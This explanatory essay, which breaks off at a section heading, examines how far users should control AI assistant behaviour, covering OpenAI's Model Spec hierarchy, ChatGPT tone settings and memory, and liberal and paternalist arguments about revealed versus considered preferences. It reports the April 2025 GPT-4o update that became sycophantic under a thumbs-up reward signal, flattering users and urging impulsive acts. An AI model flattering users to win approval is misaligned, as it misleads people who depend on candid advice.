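# Should users choose how their AI behaves? Individual choice, considered preferences and effects on others

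## What can users already choose about an AI's behaviour, and who decides the rest?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Each assistant runs on a model, a very large set of numbers that a company has adjusted, by training on text and on judgements of the model's answers, until it produces useful replies. A useful assistant can be blunt or gentle, can add many warnings or none, and can carry details from one conversation into the next. Providers, the companies that train models or offer them to the public, decide some of these behaviours and let users choose the rest. Personalisation means adapting an AI's behaviour to one user, through that user's settings or by inference from their data, and people disagree about how far it should go. The liberal view is that users know their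 own interests best and should decide. Critics reply that people sometimes choose AI behaviour they would reject on reflection, and that other people may bear the consequences.

A user who has fallen out with her sister over their mother's care might tire of balanced answers and tell her assistant to stop adding caveats and always take her side. The assistant could comply, comply but mention once that it has heard only half the story, or drop the caveats but decline to always take her side. The user has an obvious claim to decide which it does, since it is her quarrel. The business whose app she is using may have a view, the provider that trained the model may have another, and a government can bind both companies by law. The sister has no say, although the assistant's next draft may be a message to her.

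### How instructions rank

OpenAI answers questions like this in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current edition dates from 29 October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within whatever room remains. A developer is any business that builds a product on the model, such as an airline with a help desk. Governments have no rank of their own in this scheme, but they influence it through the law, which OpenAI takes into account when it writes its rules.

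OpenAI calls the ranking the chain of command. Every instruction and every policy in the document has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) separates hard rules from defaults, which are the behaviours a user gets without changing anything. Some defaults are easier to override than others.

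| Kind of rule | What it covers | How a user can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Catastrophic risk, direct physical harm, breaking the law, undermining the chain of command | Not at all |
| User-level default | Truthfulness, objectivity | By an explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level default | Tone, style | By an instruction, or implicitly through the way the conversation goes |

The assistant should refuse to help make a bomb, whoever asks. If a user asks to be roasted, it should generally comply, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. The default is to follow instructions. In an earlier edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into specific categories that called for a refusal or a safer answer.

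The October revision left this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. However, controlling the side effects of the model's actions moved from the root level, the highest rank, to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he also reports an AI model's assessment that it makes little difference in practice.

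Under these rules the woman with the sister gets most of what she asked for. Her request for fewer caveats is largely a matter of style. Asking the model to take her side affects its objectivity, which is a firmer default, but she has explicitly overridden it, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may explicitly ask for a given perspective. The model should not infer that wish by guessing what she would like to hear. In OpenAI's example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both the supporters' case and the critics' case rather than quietly slant the account to suit a Democrat, because the user stated an allegiance but did not request a slant.

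Her override has limits. If she asked for help physically harming her sister, the hard rules would apply. If she were using a family-mediation app whose owner had instructed the model to stay neutral, the owner's instruction would outrank hers. Mowshowitz also describes new guidance under which the model should check with users when it expects that they might not, on reflection, endorse their own request.

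OpenAI also makes promises about its own conduct, which matter because no instruction from a user or developer can outrank the company's. It promises never to use system messages (instructions the provider places in the conversation) to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose in products such as ChatGPT. It also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and found that they largely agreed with the Spec. It adopted changes based on the disagreements, but chose which changes to make.

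All of this concerns intended behaviour. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training can accidentally teach them something inconsistent with it. When the October edition came out, the company again conceded that current models did not fully reflect the text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside paper, also describes significant gaps between what developers promise in such documents and what their models do. A user's place in the ranking therefore affects a model's behaviour only to the extent that training puts it into effect.

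### Four ways of choosing

Users can choose a different provider or model, change their settings, ask for a particular behaviour within a conversation, or give feedback that developers later use in training.

Users who choose a provider also choose its rules for how the AI should behave. Anthropic trains Claude on its own written constitution, and Mowshowitz contrasts that document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. Within one provider, users can choose only among the models their plan includes, and only until the provider retires them. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements, shows that OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to eligible paid plans in July 2026. By November it was planning to retire that model from ordinary chat on 23 December, and it had already withdrawn GPT-4.5, o3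 and GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT over the summer and autumn.

Settings are the most visible kind of control. ChatGPT users start from a preset personality, and Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now* lists eight: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Users can also ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists. OpenAI announced these controls on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says these choices carry over into new chats. OpenAI says they affect tone and style but not capabilities, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*. For example, another OpenAI help page says that someone who has picked Friendly and asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs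 should get plain working code without the chattiness.

Custom instructions let users ask for more than the tone controls just listed, because they are free text. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as the place to say what ChatGPT should know about you and how you prefer it to respond, and they apply to every new conversation. None of the tone controls sets how much ChatGPT agrees with the user, but the user with the sister could write her demand into her custom instructions once instead of repeating it in each conversation.

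Memory affects an AI's behaviour less visibly. ChatGPT can retain details from past conversations, and users can ask what it has kept or tell it to remember or forget something, as Developments Today's *OpenAI's message is simple* notes. A saved memory can also change the effect of another setting. For example, a remembered preference for serious answers may override or mute a playful preset. Since October the Spec has included a section on handling such context. When comparing job offers, for instance, a model may apply the user's earlier remark that she wants predictable hours, provided it shows the assumption and lets her correct it.

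Users can also adjust or mask the chosen personality with a request in the conversation. Where two of a user's own instructions conflict, the later one takes precedence. In OpenAI's test case, a person who has told the assistant to stop them ordering sweets on impulse then asks for a lava cake. The model should check first and order the cake if the person confirms the exception, so users can't make the earlier instruction binding. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds that the model should order cupcakes for a child's class without asking. Mowshowitz accepts checking first as a valid option but thinks it too weak. He thinks people should be able to bind themselves with an instruction that is at least a considerable nuisance to undo later.

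### How ratings change the model

A user's settings apply only to their own account. The model receives custom instructions and memories as extra text alongside the user's message, and its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) don't change. Feedback can change the weights, which can affect everyone who uses that model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, each response is scored, and the engineers update the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The score, called the reward signal, combines measures of whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe,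 whether it fits the Model Spec and whether users like it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can show whether users like it. A common technique is to train a second model on past ratings to predict how people would rate new answers.

The weight given to each signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the candid answer. If the thumbs signal gets 40 per cent of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though each answer's scores on the two signals are the same as before.

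OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on Friday 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it the following Monday. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated users beyond what the facts warranted. It endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight.

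That account is the company's own early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed, so it doesn't justify blaming the whole episode on thumbs ratings. It does show that pooled ratings from many users can alter how the model treats people who never rated anything, though a single rating has almost no effect. Users can also contribute without clicking a rating, since OpenAI looks at side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use in such trials.

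Training on approval can conflict with the rule about the committed Democrat. Within a conversation, the model is not supposed to guess that a user wants agreement and supply it unasked, but the training can build that guess into the model for everyone. OpenAI was still adjusting the level of flattery eighteen months later, when it introduced a difference between plans that users had not asked for. On 29 October 2026, it made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans and for those not signed in, while the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro stayed the same.

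### What a preference is, and who bears the cost

A thumbs-up is evidence of a revealed preference, which is what a person appears to want based on what they choose, click, rate or keep using. A stated preference is what they say they want, either when asked or in written instructions. A deliberative, or considered, preference is what they would want after informed and unhurried reflection. The three can differ for the same user. The woman in the quarrel might give a thumbs-up to every reply that calls her sister selfish, while her custom instructions ask for honest advice. After a calm week and a long talk with her sister, she might wish the assistant had asked what her sister was coping with.

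Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, draws a similar line between revealed and "ideal" preferences, and notes that methods for training models on human values concentrate on the revealed kind. Li worries that behaviour can reflect a person's circumstances, or a trade-off with something else they value, and that a dataset of choices seldom records which. Under the October Spec, the model should take a user's reflection into account without presuming what she will conclude. If she is about to send an angry email, the model can say she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. That would risk paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for their own good.

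An externality is a harm or benefit that a choice brings to people who did not make it. The sister is harmed in this way if a partisan assistant makes the quarrel harder to settle, and so is a stranger whose model has become more flattering because other people rewarded flattery. A switching cost is the money, time or accumulated context a user gives up to change provider. Someone who has spent a year teaching ChatGPT about her family, her work and how she likes to be spoken to can open an account with a rival in minutes, but she may have to do much of the teaching again.

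## Why might users be the best judges of how their AI should behave?

The woman who told her assistant to take her side could defend that instruction by saying that she knows her family and OpenAI doesn't. She could also say that the decision is hers because the quarrel is hers, even if she decides badly. Liberal writers have defended individual choice on both grounds. It helps to keep these arguments separate, because evidence that people misjudge what helps them would weaken her claim to know best much more than her claim that the decision is hers.

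### Knowing most and caring most

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that adults of ordinary understanding care more about their own well-being than anyone else does, except perhaps people closely attached to them, and know their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Society has to act on general presumptions, which may be false, and which outsiders may misapply even when they are true. An AI provider might presume, for example, that grieving people want gentle answers. That could be right for most of them but wrong for a widower who is tired of being handled gently and wants a plain explanation of how probate works.

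Mill thinks the strongest argument against interfering in purely personal conduct is that when the public does interfere, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. This argument can hold even if people often make mistakes about their own lives, so a critic has to show both that users choose badly and that somebody else would choose better. Mill adds that letting others constrain a person for his own good is a far greater evil than the errors he is likely to make against advice. He offers no measurement for this, and critics will probably resist this claim most.

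The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made a related argument about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He thought that whether one central authority or many separate people should do the planning depended on which arrangement would make fuller use of what people already know. Much of that knowledge is about particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone by next week. Statistics can't give a central authority this knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on it.

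A company that trains a model on pooled ratings has a problem similar to the statistician's. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that training usually relies on people picking the better of two responses, which doesn't record their reasons or how strongly they feel. A nurse who rejects an answer because it buried the dosage under warnings looks the same in the data as someone who rejects it for being too long.

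Hayek conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. The nurse knows what she needs the answer for, but the AI provider may know more about how a setting affects the people who use it, since it can run trials and she can't. Hayek also accepted that the man on the spot needs information from elsewhere, and he thought prices supplied it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to learn why. A warmth control provides no such signal, so if extra warmth made the answers less accurate, the user couldn't tell from the control.

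Technology may also have weakened Hayek's argument. No planner in 1945 could have followed each citizen's circumstances, but an assistant with a year of memories has a good deal of information about one user's job, health and family. It might set its own bluntness better than a developer's general rule would, and perhaps better than a user who hasn't checked her settings for months. It has more trouble learning how much she cares about one thing compared with another. For example, a saved training schedule shows that she plans to run a marathon, but not whether she would rather finish it or sleep properly this month.

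### What remains if users choose badly

Other parts of the liberal case don't depend on users being good judges. In his chapter on individuality, Mill argues for "experiments of living", because people can find out what a way of life is worth only when somebody tries it. Failures are useful too, since they show others what to avoid. An office worker who asks for merciless criticism of every email may discover a habit worth copying, or may become too anxious to write to anyone, and colleagues could learn from either result if they saw it. But people mostly talk to their assistants in private, so a bad setting can keep failing thousands of users separately without anybody learning from it.

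Mill also thinks choosing is good for the person who does it. He thinks perception, judgement and self-control are like muscles, and that people exercise them only by making choices. Someone who follows custom might end up on a good path without using any of them. Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses and try court cases, and thought replacing people with them would be a considerable loss. His argument gives users a reason to decide how their assistant behaves even when an expert would decide better. It also gives them a reason to be careful about what they decide, because a user who chooses to have an assistant plan her week, answer her friends and pick her books gives up many other choices.

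People also disagree about what to aim for. *On Liberty* compares finding a life that suits someone to finding a coat or boots that fit, which takes either tailoring or a wide choice. The same way of living can stimulate one person and crush another. John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) argues that careful and well-meaning people will go on disagreeing about how to live, because the evidence is complicated and they weigh it in the light of different experiences. A religious user may want an assistant that treats prayer as a serious response to trouble, while her neighbour wants one that never brings it up. More research won't show how religious the default should be. Either of them could still choose settings that serve her aims poorly, so this argument supports letting users choose their own aims more strongly than it supports deferring to every setting they pick.

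The claim that paternalism is disrespectful goes further, because it applies even when the interference works. Mill objected to limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, because he thought this suited only a society that treated its labouring classes as children or savages. Feinberg's *Legal Paternalism* also begins by comparing paternalism to parents telling their children what to eat and when to sleep. Suppose a novelist asks for harsh criticism of her draft, and the provider quietly softens it because its data show that harshly criticised writers tend to give up. Even if she finishes the book, she could still be angry when she finds out. Her complaint would be that the provider managed her when it should have dealt with her openly, and telling her that it worked would not answer that.

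How far this complaint applies depends on what the provider did and why. A human editor who refuses to write flattering reports doesn't insult the writers who want them, and a company that openly declines to offer a fawning mode looks more like that editor than like the one who secretly softened the criticism. If the company left out the mode because it was expensive to build, nobody would call the decision paternalistic, but people might if the aim was to protect users from themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that one definition of paternalism may suit doctors and patients while another suits a state that bans unhealthy foods. Mill and Feinberg wrote mainly about law and, in Mill's case, social pressure, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a company deciding what to sell.

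Part of that adjustment comes from concentrated power. A handful of companies train the assistants that more than a billion people use. If users can't choose how bluntly an assistant speaks or which points of view it takes seriously, staff at those companies choose for nearly everyone. Even if they chose well this year, users would have no control over what the same companies, or their next owners, chose the year after. Mill thought that the power to compel others corrupts the person who has it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale see a precedent in social media, where platforms presented themselves as neutral while their ranking and moderation rules determined what billions of people saw. By the time the public understood this, the platforms were very hard to avoid.

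A company's mistake also reaches more people than a single user's. A user who picks a bad setting gets one bad assistant, but OpenAI's sycophantic update reached everyone who used that model. That is a reason to spread decisions out even among people who are no wiser than the company. The argument is limited, though, because providers also decide which options users get, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's personalities. Individual settings are also only one way to check a company's power, and a law or a public vote might work better for some rules.

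### When personal settings beat a shared default

A constructed example shows how good users' judgement has to be. Three people use the same assistant, and their ideal levels of bluntness on a ten-point scale are 2, 5 and 8. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between their ideal and the bluntness they get, so being 3 points out is nine times as bad as being 1 point out. With a shared default of 5, the losses are 9, 0 and 9, for a total of 18. If each person accurately chooses their own setting, the total is 0. If each misses their ideal by 3 points, the total is 27, which is worse than with the default.

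The general rule follows in a few lines. Write *x* for a user's ideal, *m* for the average of everyone's ideals and *d* for the default. The distance *x* − *d* equals (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *d*). When this is squared and averaged over all users, the cross terms cancel, because distances above and below the average add up to zero. This leaves:

average loss under the default = variance of the ideals + (*m* − *d*)²

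The variance is the average squared distance of the ideals from their mean, here 18 / 3 = 6. The best possible default is the mean, which makes the last term zero and leaves the variance as the average loss. Under personal choice, the average loss is the average squared mistake, so personal choice beats the best default when that average is smaller than the variance. In this example, users can each be wrong by up to about 2.4 points, the square root of 6, and still do better on average than under the best default.

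That comparison favors the provider because it assumes that the provider knows the mean. If the provider wrongly sets the default at 7, the three users lose 25, 4 and 1, for a total of 30. Even users who miss by 3 would then lose less in total by choosing for themselves. Mill's suspicion of outsiders and Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge both bear on how much loss the provider's error adds.

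All of the extra loss in the total of 27 falls on the user in the middle, who already had the right setting and changed it. The users whose ideals are 2 and 8 can't miss by 3 away from the middle without leaving the scale, so both end up at 5, where the default would have put them, and lose the same 9 points as before. Optional settings are therefore safer than compulsory ones, provided that people who are content with the default leave them alone. But someone who misjudges her own ideal may not realise that the default already suits her.

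If the only aim were to minimise this loss, a provider could often do better than both arrangements by following each user's request only part of the way. Take a large population whose ideals have a mean of 5 and a variance of 6, and whose mistakes average zero, have a mean square of 9 and are unrelated to their ideals. The best policy is to move 6 / (6 + 9), or 40 per cent, of the way from the default of 5 to whatever the user asks for. Average loss falls to 3.6, compared with 6 for the default and 9 for personal choice. But a user who asks for 8 would get 6.2, and unless the provider told her, she would have the same complaint as the novelist. The arguments from respect and power imply that the loss function omits something. If each person's having decided for herself is worth more than 3 points, personal choice is better in the original example even with mistakes of 3.

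Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, describe another way that matching users' preferences can serve them poorly. In their model, an algorithm cuts a long list of options down to a short one, and a person who sometimes misreads her own preferences picks from what is left. In their example, a driver called Alice chooses among three routes, of which only the best has any value to her. She mistakes the second-best route for the best one time in ten, so on her own she chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time. An algorithm that shared her exact ranking and offered her the top two routes would not improve on this, because those are the two she confuses. If it offered her the best and the worst instead, she would pick the best every time.

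So a shortlist that fits Alice's preferences less closely can leave her better off. This holds only if the algorithm's mistakes aren't too harmful, and in this example it also has to identify the best route and keep it on the list. Song and colleagues also ask when one algorithm can make every type of user better off than choosing alone would. The algorithm that produces the most total benefit is never random, but in some cases only an algorithm with some randomness helps everyone. A provider that maximises the total may therefore serve some groups poorly, as the default of 5 did for the users at 2 and 8.

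These are mostly mathematical results about shortlists, and a tone control works differently. A liberal can accept them fairly easily, because Alice still makes the final decision. But they count against the assumption that the most closely personalised assistant is always the most useful.

### How far users' wishes differ

The variance in the bluntness example was made up, and surveys are needed to measure how much people's wishes really vary. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who were asked to describe in a few sentences how an AI should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and fewer than a quarter of people asked for any other single value. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views.

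The low percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement. Answers averaged about 40 words and show what was at the top of people's minds, so someone who left out kindness may not have thought of it. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, and two people who sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately. Opposite requests are better evidence of disagreement. Some people wanted an AI to behave like a human and others wanted it not to, and some welcomed safety restrictions that others regarded as censorship. No single default can satisfy both sides. Many people also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. A settings menu can preserve that distinction, which is lost in a single average.

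These differences are compatible with the broad agreement OpenAI found in its survey about the Model Spec. People can accept a set of rules a company shows them and still ask for different things when they start without one.

People's wishes also differ over how much an AI should decide. Wiesenfeld and Nov asked people about four designs for an adviser in health and finance, and participants consistently rejected the designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred a human expert to give information and a recommendation, but an AI to give only information. This fits the liberal case well, although participants were stating preferences about imagined situations. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* quotes the researchers' own caveat that many people continue to use AI systems that make decisions for them.

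An experiment on negotiation suggests that people who want control can end up with worse results. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants bargained with help from an AI that acted as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. Asked which they would use again, 107 chose the adviser, 47 the delegate and 37 the coach. Yet the delegate had produced the highest welfare, while leaving participants with the least control. Many of those who preferred the adviser said they did so because the AI performed well, which looks like a mistake if they were comparing it with the delegate. Others mentioned trust and control. If they valued control for itself, it may have been reasonable to give up some welfare for it, and an outsider who counted only the bargaining results would have misjudged their choice.

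Two papers from November 2026 indicate that one overall setting for autonomy would be too crude. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) gave separate judgments about how much work an AI should do, how far it should lead, how closely people should stay involved and who should make the important decisions. They also wanted to keep some activities because they valued taking part, which is close to Mill's point about exercising one's faculties. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people read advice from three AI advisers, then chose which of them, if any, to use for new tasks. Their choices shifted towards advisers whose recommendations matched their own values, although the new option to decline may have contributed. A provider could therefore be wrong to assume that people would trust an adviser with a task because they had liked reading its advice. The shift may also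 mean that people don't have one settled preference to report, which would be as much a problem for the liberal as for the provider.

### Exceptions liberals already accept

Mill allowed several exceptions. If a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think properly. Someone who writes "always take my side" at midnight after a screaming match might count as too agitated. But because that exception covers only their state that night, it would justify asking them again in the morning, not permanently judging that they can't be trusted with the setting. Mill also thought the law could require warning labels on poison without violating anyone's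 liberty, since a buyer can't wish not to know what he has bought. By the same reasoning, a plain notice that a setting makes the assistant less critical wouldn't violate the user's liberty.

Mill also denied that anyone could be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the liberty that was the reason for respecting his choice. A weaker version of this objection would apply to an AI setting that nobody could undo. Most AI settings take seconds to reverse, which is one reason for liberals not to worry much about them. But the same reasoning makes it somewhat hard for liberals to judge the case of a user who wants her assistant to refuse her sweets even when she begs. She is giving up a little freedom later to get something she wants more, and Mill's example is too extreme to settle whether she should be allowed to.

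Mill found it harder to decide how to treat companies that profit from a harmful choice. He was sure that people must be free to gamble, but couldn't decide whether someone else should be free to keep a gambling-house. He was firmer about alcohol, arguing that dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil and justified restrictions on them that would otherwise infringe liberty. A provider that earned more when lonely people talked to its assistant all night would have a similar interest, and a liberal could consistently regulate that provider without regulating its users. But a rule about what sellers may offer also limits what buyers can get, and Mill objected to bans on buying opium or poison for that reason.

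Mill also doubted that buyers can judge things meant to improve them, such as education, because those who need it most may want it least. A student who sets an AI tutor to give answers without explanations could well be one of them. A liberal would reply that we should make a better tutor available and explain why it is better, but leave the choice to the student if they are an adult.

According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg held that harm to oneself is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition when the choice is voluntary enough, and always a good reason when it isn't. This view, called soft paternalism, protects people from choices that aren't fully theirs, for instance because they are confused or misinformed. Hard paternalism would also overrule informed, voluntary choices.

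Soft paternalism could undermine much of the liberal case if the standard for a voluntary choice were high. Few users understand how a model is trained, and most have never seen a comparison of the answers that different settings produce, so on a strict view hardly anyone chooses a personality voluntarily. Liberals reply that the standard should rise with the stakes, as Feinberg thought. Picking Cynical over Friendly requires very little understanding, far less than letting an assistant manage one's savings. Giving users information usually fixes ignorance, and the objection no longer applies to a user who still wants the setting after reading a clear explanation. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005), however, comes from a philosopher with strong liberal instincts who considers Feinberg's critique of paternalism the most thorough by any liberal and was once convinced by it, but is now less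 sure.

Sarah Conly rejects the presumption in favour of choice altogether. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people predictably choose in ways that defeat their own goals, and that governments may therefore forbid some choices even when people make them voluntarily. She would allow a ban only if the choice really conflicts with the person's long-term goals, the ban works, its benefits exceed its costs, and it is the most efficient way to prevent the harm. Cigarettes are one of her main examples. She argues that such bans aren't disrespectful, because respecting people doesn't require pretending that they reason better than they do, and because legislators have the same weaknesses as everyone else.

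Conly appeals to people's own ends, so pointing out that they have different ideas of a good life doesn't answer her. But a liberal can reply that cigarettes are an unusually favourable case for her. Nearly all smokers want to avoid lung cancer, so, in the terms of the bluntness example, their ideals hardly vary and their mistakes are large. With tone, by contrast, a man who asks for gentle answers after his wife's death may want comfort for its own sake, in which case the setting doesn't frustrate any further goal of his. Conly has a better case against an assistant that always praises the business plan of someone who badly wants the business to succeed. Even there, her own conditions would require evidence that the praise does harm and that a warning wouldn't prevent the harm with less burden than a ban.

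## How can what people choose differ from what they would choose on reflection?

Conly's case for bans depends on showing that people choose against their own goals. That claim makes no sense to someone who treats choices as the only evidence of what people want, because whatever they pick is then what they preferred. Many economists have held something close to this view, and many people who train AI models rely on it in practice.

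Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists could build a theory of the consumer from purchases alone, without guessing what people were thinking. A shopper who buys A when she could have had B reveals that she prefers A. This inference works only if her choices are consistent, so she should not pick B at another time when A is available. If a user chooses the blunt version of an answer over the gentle one on Monday and reverses her choice on Tuesday, with nothing else changed, her choices reveal no preference between them.

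The condition only compares a person's choices with one another. A man who takes the flattering version every day for ten years satisfies it, even if the flattery is ruining his business. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that economists can treat choices as signs of someone's true objectives, or can use "preferred" to mean only "chosen". In the second sense, the man certainly prefers flattery, but we can't conclude from this that flattery is good for him.

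*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem from earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann. A record of someone's choices fits two theories equally well: that she is pursuing what she wants, or that she wants the opposite and is perversely avoiding it. The choices alone can't rule out the second theory, so we reject it because of what we already know about people.

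AI developers usually allow for some error in people's choices. They often assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*rU*), where *U* is the option's expected utility (how good the person expects it to be) and *r* measures how reliably people pick the better option. If *r* is 1, people choosing between two answers will pick the better one about 73 per cent of the time when it is worth one point more. Developers use the same formula to infer what answers are worth from people's choices. If people pick a flattering answer 73 per cent of the time, developers infer that it is worth one point more than the alternative. This is reasonable if mistakes are random. But if most people lean towards flattery for the same reason, collecting more ratings will make developers more certain of their estimate without correcting that shared bias.

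### Why choices and considered wishes come apart

Missing information is the simplest cause. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and households often fail to find the cheapest. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) are sceptical of most claims that people's choices are mistaken, but they accept this one because it's safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. A woman who trusts an assistant's praise of her business plan, without knowing that training on approval has made the assistant overly generous, is in a similar position. If she learned this and no longer wanted the praise, few people would say that her earlier choice showed what she really wanted.

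Present bias can affect even people who have all the facts. It means giving extra weight to whatever happens now, so a choice made in the moment can differ from one made in advance. Suppose someone shows her assistant a job application. A flattering answer is worth +6 to her now, because it feels good, and −8 later, when the employer turns her down. A candid answer is worth 0 now and +2 later. Without present bias, she would value the flattering answer at −2 and the candid one at +2.

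Now suppose she gives anything that happens later half its full weight. When she is about to read the answer, the two options look like this:

flattery: 6 + 0.5 × (−8) = 2

candour: 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

She picks flattery. If she had chosen a week earlier, all the effects would have been in the future, and she would have halved all of them:

flattery: 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1

candour: 0.5 × (0 + 2) = 1

She picks candour. Nothing about the answers has changed, and she hasn't learned anything in between. With these payoffs, anyone who gives later effects less than 0.6 of their full weight will reverse their choice in the same way. Economists' standard version of this model also discounts each further period a little more, which the example leaves out.

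People tend to write custom instructions in advance and to click a thumbs-up just after reading an answer. Present bias could therefore explain why the woman in the quarrel asks for honest advice in her settings but then gives a thumbs-up to replies that take her side.

People's passing states can also affect their choices about the future. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Impatience doesn't explain the result, because a snack eaten a week later can't relieve today's hunger. The workers seem to have found it easier to imagine being hungry because they already were. Similarly, if someone sets up an assistant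 on a lonely evening, her loneliness might influence how she chooses to have it talk to her on other evenings too.

Habit is harder to classify as a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research that explains habits as a way to avoid the effort of planning when time is short. Relying on habit is often sensible, but it can cause problems when circumstances change. Choosing can also alter what people like. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review studies in which people came to value an option more after picking it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. For example, a student who tries an assistant for one essay because it is the first app on her phone may be using it for every essay by spring. Her usage record would then look like evidence of a strong preference, although she had hardly any at the start.

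The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described how a person's desires can conflict at a single moment. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguished first-order desires, to do or have something, from second-order desires, about what to desire. His unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. The woman in the quarrel may enjoy hearing that her sister is selfish and wish that she didn't enjoy it, but her thumbs-up records only the enjoyment.

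The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1975 that a second-order desire is still just a desire, and that being about other desires doesn't make it the person's real desire or give it any special authority. For example, a woman whose parents taught her that anger is shameful might wish she didn't want to complain about her sister, but the complaint may reflect her values more than the shame does.

Reflection may not help at all with preferences that people have adapted to poor options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster focused on people who stop wanting what they can't have without noticing that this is why they stopped. He distinguished them from people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can get. Kanwal and Tran note that feminist and critical race scholars make a related argument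 that inequality shapes what people want from work and how far they stand up for themselves.

A man who has waited a year for therapy may say he would now rather talk to a chatbot. He might still say so after a week of calm thought, because both his wishes and his considered judgement may have adapted to the wait. A better test would be whether he would still prefer the chatbot if a therapist could see him tomorrow. But some people really do prefer chatbots, and if outsiders can call any contentment "adapted", they can dismiss any preference they want to.

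### A model in which engagement rises and welfare falls

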